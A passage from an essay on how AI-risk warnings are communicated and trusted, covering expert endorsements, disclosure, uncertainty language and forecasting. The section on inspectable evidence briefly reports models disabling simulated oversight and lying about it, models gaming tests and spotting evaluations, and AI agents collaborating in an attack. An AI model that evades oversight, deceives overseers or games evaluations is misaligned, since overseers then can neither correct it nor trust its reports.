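Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and the other eight did not move. Two people are far too few to show that experts became less worried, but the lack of any upward movement is more informative. If experts had been as likely to move up as the newcomers in the first row, the chance of none of the ten doing so would be about 1 in 10,000. If they had been as likely to move up as the well-read group in the row above them, it would be about 8%. So experts almost certainly responded differently from newcomers, but they may have responded much like other people who knew the subject well.

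The audience chose to attend an event about a book whose title says that everyone will die, so we can't infer from their reactions how the general public would respond. We can't even infer how the rest of the room responded, because half of those present did not complete both surveys, and some who were unimpressed may have left without answering the second.

Because there was no control group, Kestin and Soares also can't say what caused the change. People who have just heard a speaker argue that the danger is great know which answer he wants when they are asked the same question again, and may feel pressure to give it. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. A randomly chosen half of the audience could have served as a control group by answering the second survey before the talk or by attending a lecture on something else.

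Comparing newcomers with experts might help to separate the force of an argument from the authority of the person making it. If Yudkowsky is right that a complete argument makes its author's authority irrelevant, people who already know the argument should hardly change their views when they hear it again, however eminent the speaker, while newcomers should change theirs because the reasons are new to them. The Harvard results fit this prediction, but they fit a less flattering explanation equally well, in which newcomers deferred to a confident author on a Harvard stage and missed flaws that the experts saw. Both groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the experts didn't change less simply because they were already more worried.

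Another problem is that Kestin and Soares sorted people by familiarity but asked about it only after the event, when someone whose mind had just changed might well decide that she had known little beforehand. They also didn't ask whether anyone's trust in Soares, or in the AI safety field, had changed. Some of those who moved up may have trusted him less by the end of the evening, as the listener in the invented example did.

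### The missing experiment

A better experiment would randomly assign people to read the same warning from an AI scientist, a company's chief executive, a celebrity or an employee who has resigned. Half of each group would read only that the speaker believes AI could cause human extinction. The other half would also read the speaker's reasons, worded identically for every speaker. A control group would read about something else. Before and after reading, everyone would rate how probable the danger is and how competent, honest and free of conflicts of interest the speaker is.

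The researchers could use some real endorsements. Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman signed the same sentence about extinction in 2023, and Hinton and Prince Harry signed the same call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. The researchers would need about 1,600 people per speaker to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two speakers. That is 6,400 people for all four speakers, plus the control group. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their experiments.

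If critics of arguments from authority are right, the endorsement without reasons should reduce trust in the speaker more than the same claim with reasons, especially among people who initially thought the danger unlikely. The endorsement should instead raise belief in the claim with little loss of trust if defenders are right, at least when the speaker is a scientist. Researchers could survey participants again some weeks later to see whether any changes in belief or trust had lasted.

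## Better practice in communicating AI risk

Until someone runs that experiment, nobody can say how much trust people lose when they endorse a claim without giving reasons. But people who warn about AI can already make their warnings easier to check. Listeners often hear a conclusion and a name without learning how probable the speaker thinks the danger is, where the opinion came from or what the speaker stands to gain. Seven practices would help to provide this information, though all of them have drawbacks and most of the evidence for them comes from other subjects.

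### What each signer thinks

Organisers of an open letter could print a probability, a date and a few sentences of reasons next to each name. For example, an entry might read: "3% by 2100, mostly because AI could help a small group make a virus. I have worked on biosecurity for 12 years and know little about machine learning." Readers would then know that this signature supports the worry about biological weapons but is almost no evidence that machines might take over.

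The interviews with early signers of the pause letter revealed doubts about the pause that the list of names didn't show, but most of the people the interviewers emailed didn't contribute. Someone who will sign a sentence in two minutes may not spend an hour explaining her reasons, and employees may need permission from their company's lawyers. If signers gave numerical estimates, reporters would pick out the most extreme ones, and readers might mistake a hurried guess for a calculation.

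A signer could also give two estimates, one based on her own reasoning and one based on what she takes on trust. Many people would find this hard to do honestly, since few remember where their beliefs came from. It may be easier to say which steps of the argument she has checked. A machine-learning researcher could vouch for the claim that training can give a system goals its developers didn't intend, and say that she is relying on security specialists for the claim that nobody could contain such a system. She would then look less authoritative on the second claim, which is appropriate because she hasn't checked it herself.

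### Money, employment and shares

Listeners can allow for a speaker's interests only if they know about them. According to Bommasani (2025) in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, requires its authors to declare conflicts of interest at the outset. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see when evidence about a product comes from the company that sells it.

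Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always help the people being advised. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough and made less accurate estimates.

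A disclosure should help listeners decide how much to discount the speaker's claims. "Owns shares in an AI company" could describe a founder with $20 billion or a retired engineer with $2,000. The same rule should apply to salaries and grants from organisations that exist to reduce AI risk. Detailed disclosure invades people's privacy, and audiences may use it to dismiss everybody who has worked at an AI company, including those who know most about the systems. It still seems justified for people who ask the public to act on their word, but a junior researcher who signs a letter needn't disclose their finances in full.

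### Disagreement

Suppose two panels of ten experts each have a median estimate of 5%. On the first panel, all ten say 5%, while on the second, five say 0.1% and five say 9.9%. An official could reasonably take 5% as the first panel's considered view. Nobody on the second panel believes 5%, so the official would do better to ask what evidence divides the two camps. Anyone who reports an expert estimate should therefore also report the spread, and preferably the dissenters' reasons.

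Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that telling people about disagreement among scientists commonly had negative effects, such as making them believe the science less, while telling them about a measured margin of error usually did no harm. This gives campaigners a reason to keep quiet about dissent, but they can hardly do so with AI, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both famous and contradict each other in public. A listener who first hears about LeCun from an opponent of the campaign will wonder what else the campaigners left out.

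### Fixed terms for uncertainty

Words such as "could" and "might" are compatible with almost any probability. The IPCC assigns a fixed probability range to each of its likelihood terms, and the table applies four of these terms to estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The estimates answer somewhat different questions.

| IPCC term | Probability | An estimate in this range |
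|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Roman Yampolskiy, 99% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Geoffrey Irving, about 50% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% |

The typical surveyed AI researcher gives such a disaster a 5% chance, which the climate panel would call "very unlikely". The term is correct but dangerously reassuring, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing. A warning about AI should give the number and the consequence along with the term. Numbers also make misreading less likely. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that people tended to read the panel's terms as less extreme than it intended, even with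 the definitions to hand, and that putting the numerical range in the sentence helped.

The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Under its guidance, authors should report low-confidence findings only on subjects of major concern, and should explain why they include them. Extinction from AI would clearly be such a subject. A fair summary might be that experts' estimates run from exceptionally unlikely to virtually certain, with low confidence in all of them. Few campaigners would want to use this as a slogan, but it would answer the complaint that P(doom) figures imply a precision nobody has.

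*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) found that giving a numerical range with a figure reduced people's trust in the figure and its source only slightly. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, and the vague verbal statements reduced their trust more than the ranges did.

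This is encouraging for writers who prefer "between 1% and 10%" to "there is some uncertainty". However, an unemployment rate with a margin of error is still a measurement, unlike the estimates in the table. Those estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, and a reader could reasonably conclude from such a range that nobody knows.

### Forecasts that can fail

When a predicted disaster doesn't arrive, the person who predicted it can nearly always say that it is still coming. A forecast with a date, a probability and a test removes this excuse. Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents is more specific than most, but he said only that such a swarm "might" be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing has happened by then, he could still say that it was possible. A version that someone could score would read: "There is a 15% chance that before 12 September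 2027, AI agents acting without human direction will cause more than $100 billion of damage." The 15% is invented, since Amodei gave no probability.

A single forecast that gives an event a 15% chance proves little about the forecaster's accuracy, because such an event usually doesn't happen. A forecaster who publishes 40 of them should expect about six to come true. If 20 do, or none, readers have some evidence that her probabilities are wrong. She should settle the list in advance and have someone else score it.

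The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions in an annual report on AI and later grades them. In *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), he announces the ninth edition and mentions three past predictions, all of which came true. Readers can look up his failed predictions in earlier editions, and most pundits don't provide such a record. But he chooses what to predict, grades the predictions himself and invests in the companies he writes about.

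Publishing scores can also penalize forecasters for useful warnings. If a forecaster says that an AI-designed virus will probably escape within two years, and laboratories tighten their rules, her forecast will look wrong because they acted on it. She can partly avoid this by making the forecast conditional on the rules staying the same. The larger limitation is that a good record on shorter-term questions gives little reason to trust a forecaster about extinction, judging by the 2022 tournament.

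### Evidence that outsiders can inspect

Researchers can demonstrate part of the case for AI risk. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A listener can see from this, without trusting anyone's opinion about extinction, that a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. She can also see that this failure is far from a catastrophe.

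Publishing the conditions of a test matters as much as publishing the result. In some experiments, AI models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Someone who hears only that an AI switched off its supervision and lied will be more alarmed than someone who also knows about the instruction. The result still matters, because a real user might give a careless instruction too, but a critic who discovers that the instruction was left out can easily discredit the whole story.

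Model evaluations, in which developers or outside testers measure what a system can do and how it behaves, have become harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a reassuring result may not predict how a model will act after release. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold important information. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, but most such efforts are voluntary.

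Incident reports avoid the artificiality of tests, but outsiders still depend on what companies choose to reveal. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that further details had come out by mid-August, including that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. They also note that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI systems but was not releasing it. If the public can't see how a model was tested, it has to take the government's word that the model passed, which is another argument from authority.

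Full publication isn't always wise. A detailed account of how an AI system got into a network, or of which steps in making a pathogen it could explain, might help the next attacker. Independent evaluators can examine the dangerous details and publish a summary. Readers then have to trust the evaluators, but the evaluators have seen the evidence and don't work for the company that sells the product.

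### The *International AI Safety Report*

Few laypeople will read test results or score forecasts, so others have to do it for them. The *International AI Safety Report* is the most ambitious attempt to give this job to an organised group instead of a few famous individuals. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio chairs its team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

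The 2026 International AI Safety Report brought together people who disagree in public. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks P(doom) estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. The companies that reviewed it included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. This range is a better safeguard against groupthink than several hundred signatures from people who already agree.

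According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. A campaigner who writes that "100 experts agree" with one of its sentences is claiming too much, because many of the experts who contributed to the report may disagree with that sentence.

#### How it records disagreement

On whether people could lose control of AI, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others find them implausible. They cite six works for the first view and four for the second. This is fair to both sides, but a reader can't tell how many experts hold each view or what probability they mean by "plausible".

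The report explains some of the reasons experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. For people to lose control, AI systems would need certain abilities, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. Experts who disagree about the overall risk may disagree about only one of these conditions, and a reader can look up the evidence on each. The report also gives numerical forecasts about the speed of AI research. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that the next few years would include a period in which six years' worth of progress takes only two. Superforecasters gave 8%. The report's writers could have asked contributors for similar estimates about loss of control and published the whole range, which would have been more useful to a minister than references to "some" and "others".

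#### What critics say

Bommasani, who helped write the 2025 edition, considers it the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. But he argues that a synthesis only collects what researchers have already found, and that nobody has a proper process for helping AI scientists reach agreement. He wants NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to create one modelled on that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's working groups meet repeatedly and try to agree through discussion rather than voting. When they can't agree, they describe the alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

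Bommasani acknowledges an important objection to this model, which is that groups seeking consensus tend to settle on the middle of the range and may leave out extreme possibilities. In its 2007 report, for instance, the IPCC excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow from its sea-level projections because scientists couldn't yet model them well. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process for AI might produce excellent advice on how to test models and almost none about extinction. NeurIPS would also have a conflict of interest, because it depends heavily on the AI industry for money.

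In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues focused on risks from the most advanced systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. That division of labour is sensible, but critics who say that talk of future catastrophe crowds out present harms will notice the omissions. An official who reads only this report will also get a lopsided picture of how AI affects people.

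The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to endorse the February 2026 edition, although it had commented on earlier drafts. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed this, but it isn't clear whether American officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements. The report was supposed to give governments an account of the evidence that they could all accept, so it is a serious weakness that the country with most of the leading AI companies did not endorse it.

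A review on this scale is also slow. The report used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control. Its only examples of models copying themselves to new servers came from the laboratory. Five months after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't refute the report's conclusion, because the report reserves "loss of control" for cases where people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. But its account of what AI systems had done outside the laboratory was already out of date. The team had tried to keep up by issuing interim updates between the two editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities in October, and the second covered safeguards in November.

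#### A second review

The United Nations panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva that month, as Brookings notes in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel covers a wider range of subjects than the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, including human rights, culture and the environment.

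Two reviews are better than one if different people write them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by the researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis for several complementary reports with varied contributors. But Bengio, who is among the most prominent scientists warning about extinction, chairs one of the existing reviews and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. Nothing suggests that he has misused either position, but a listener shouldn't treat agreement between the two reviews as fully independent. Appointing a different chair for one of them would be an easy improvement.

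When the United Nations report came out, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but it would also be true if the chance were one in a million. Bengio heads two scientific reviews, yet his statement to the press left out the probability of that harm, which is the number listeners most need.

### The extinction statement, rewritten

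The 2023 statement asked governments, in 22 words, to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If its organisers had followed all seven practices, it might have looked like the example below, in which all the numbers are invented.

> We think that AI might cause human extinction and that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Half of us put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 5% or more, and our estimates range from 0.1% to 90%. We have low confidence in these numbers. Most of us (140) mainly fear that people will use AI to make weapons. The other 93 mainly fear that AI systems will escape human control. We disagree about whether companies should pause their work. Seventy of us work for AI companies or own shares in them, and 30 work for groups that campaign about AI risk. Ninety of us rely mainly on other people's judgement for our estimates. Of the 600 people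 we invited, 367 did not sign, and 40 of them explain why below. We have attached test results that anyone can examine, and forecasts for the next three years that an independent judge will score.

Unlike the original, this version would let a reader set aside the 90 signers who rely on other people and look at what the other 143 think. It would also show her that fewer than half of the signers are mainly worried about machines escaping control, keep her from mistaking the statement for a call to stop AI research, and give her the objections of 40 people who refused to sign.

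But the invented version is 152 words long, about seven times the length of the original, and no newspaper would print it in full. It would also have fewer signers, assuming that a third of the more than 350 people who signed the original would refuse to publish their estimates and interests.

As evidence, the lost signatures would matter surprisingly little. If the errors in every pair of signers' estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

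n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If signers' judgments have a modest correlation of 0.1, 350 signers provide as much evidence as 9.7 independent experts, 233 as much as 9.6, and 50 as much as 8.5. The figure cannot exceed 10 however many people sign, so organisers who want to provide more evidence should look for people who disagree with each other's methods rather than for more signers.

This assumes that the people who refuse are much like the people who sign, and they may not be. If all 117 missing signers had put the probability below 5%, only a third of the original 350, not half, would have put it at 5% or more. The missing signers might also include the heads of three AI companies, whose signatures were largely why the original attracted attention. Their lawyers might never have let them publish a probability that their own product would kill everyone.

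A compromise would keep the short sentence and invite every signer to fill in a public form. Newspapers could quote the sentence, and researchers and officials could consult the forms. A low response rate, such as 60 of 350 signers, would also be informative.

### Persuasion and candour

Many campaigners would say all this misses the problem. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, several argue that experts have already tried and failed to win quietly with long essays and private meetings. In a 2025 poll, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. The campaigners want ordinary people to talk to their neighbours about jobs, children and data centres, because listeners trust people like themselves and politicians respond to voters.

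John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a group that campaigns about AI risk, says his main concern is extinction but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects Congress to act on AI one way or another, and thinks the safety community's concerns "will be left out" if it avoids politics. Time matters in this argument because a perfectly documented warning may arrive too late if powerful AI is a few years away. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed, although those that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

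The commentator Anton Leicht replies that the field's greatest assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also fears that a movement that took on every issue would drop extinction, its original concern. Some people in the field think it already looks calculating. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about two years earlier, Richard Ngo said that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives when those motives tend to lead to the same outcomes as "deliberate power-seeking".

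A vivid speaker can reach people whom a cautious one can't, but the organisation behind him has to answer for what he says. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to direct its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

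Experiments on vaccines and nuclear power suggest that each side is partly right. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

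*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy, especially if they were initially neutral or opposed, but those who read the persuasive message supported nuclear power more strongly. For vaccines, readers found the two messages equally trustworthy, and the style made no difference to their intentions.

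A campaigner who needs to win one vote next month may therefore do better with the persuasive message. But the AI safety field will probably have to warn people many times, about different systems and dangers, and if each warning lowers people's trust, they will discount the next. Its audience also includes many people who start out neutral or doubtful, the group that valued balance most in Kerr's experiments. These are reasons for researchers and institutes to be candid, because their influence depends on people believing them again later. They apply less to a neighbour at a town meeting, whom nobody expects to present both sides.

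Trusted messengers can still follow most of the seven practices. A teacher can describe the coin experiment, say that experts disagree about where such mistakes will lead, and mention who paid for her training. Choosing plain words, or starting with a subject the audience already cares about, deceives nobody. But it is deceptive to hide a weakness in the argument because listeners might draw the wrong conclusion, or to recruit people for a campaign about data centres without telling them that its organisers mainly fear extinction. Sherman told a reporter that jobs and children were secondary issues for him, and he should tell his audiences too.
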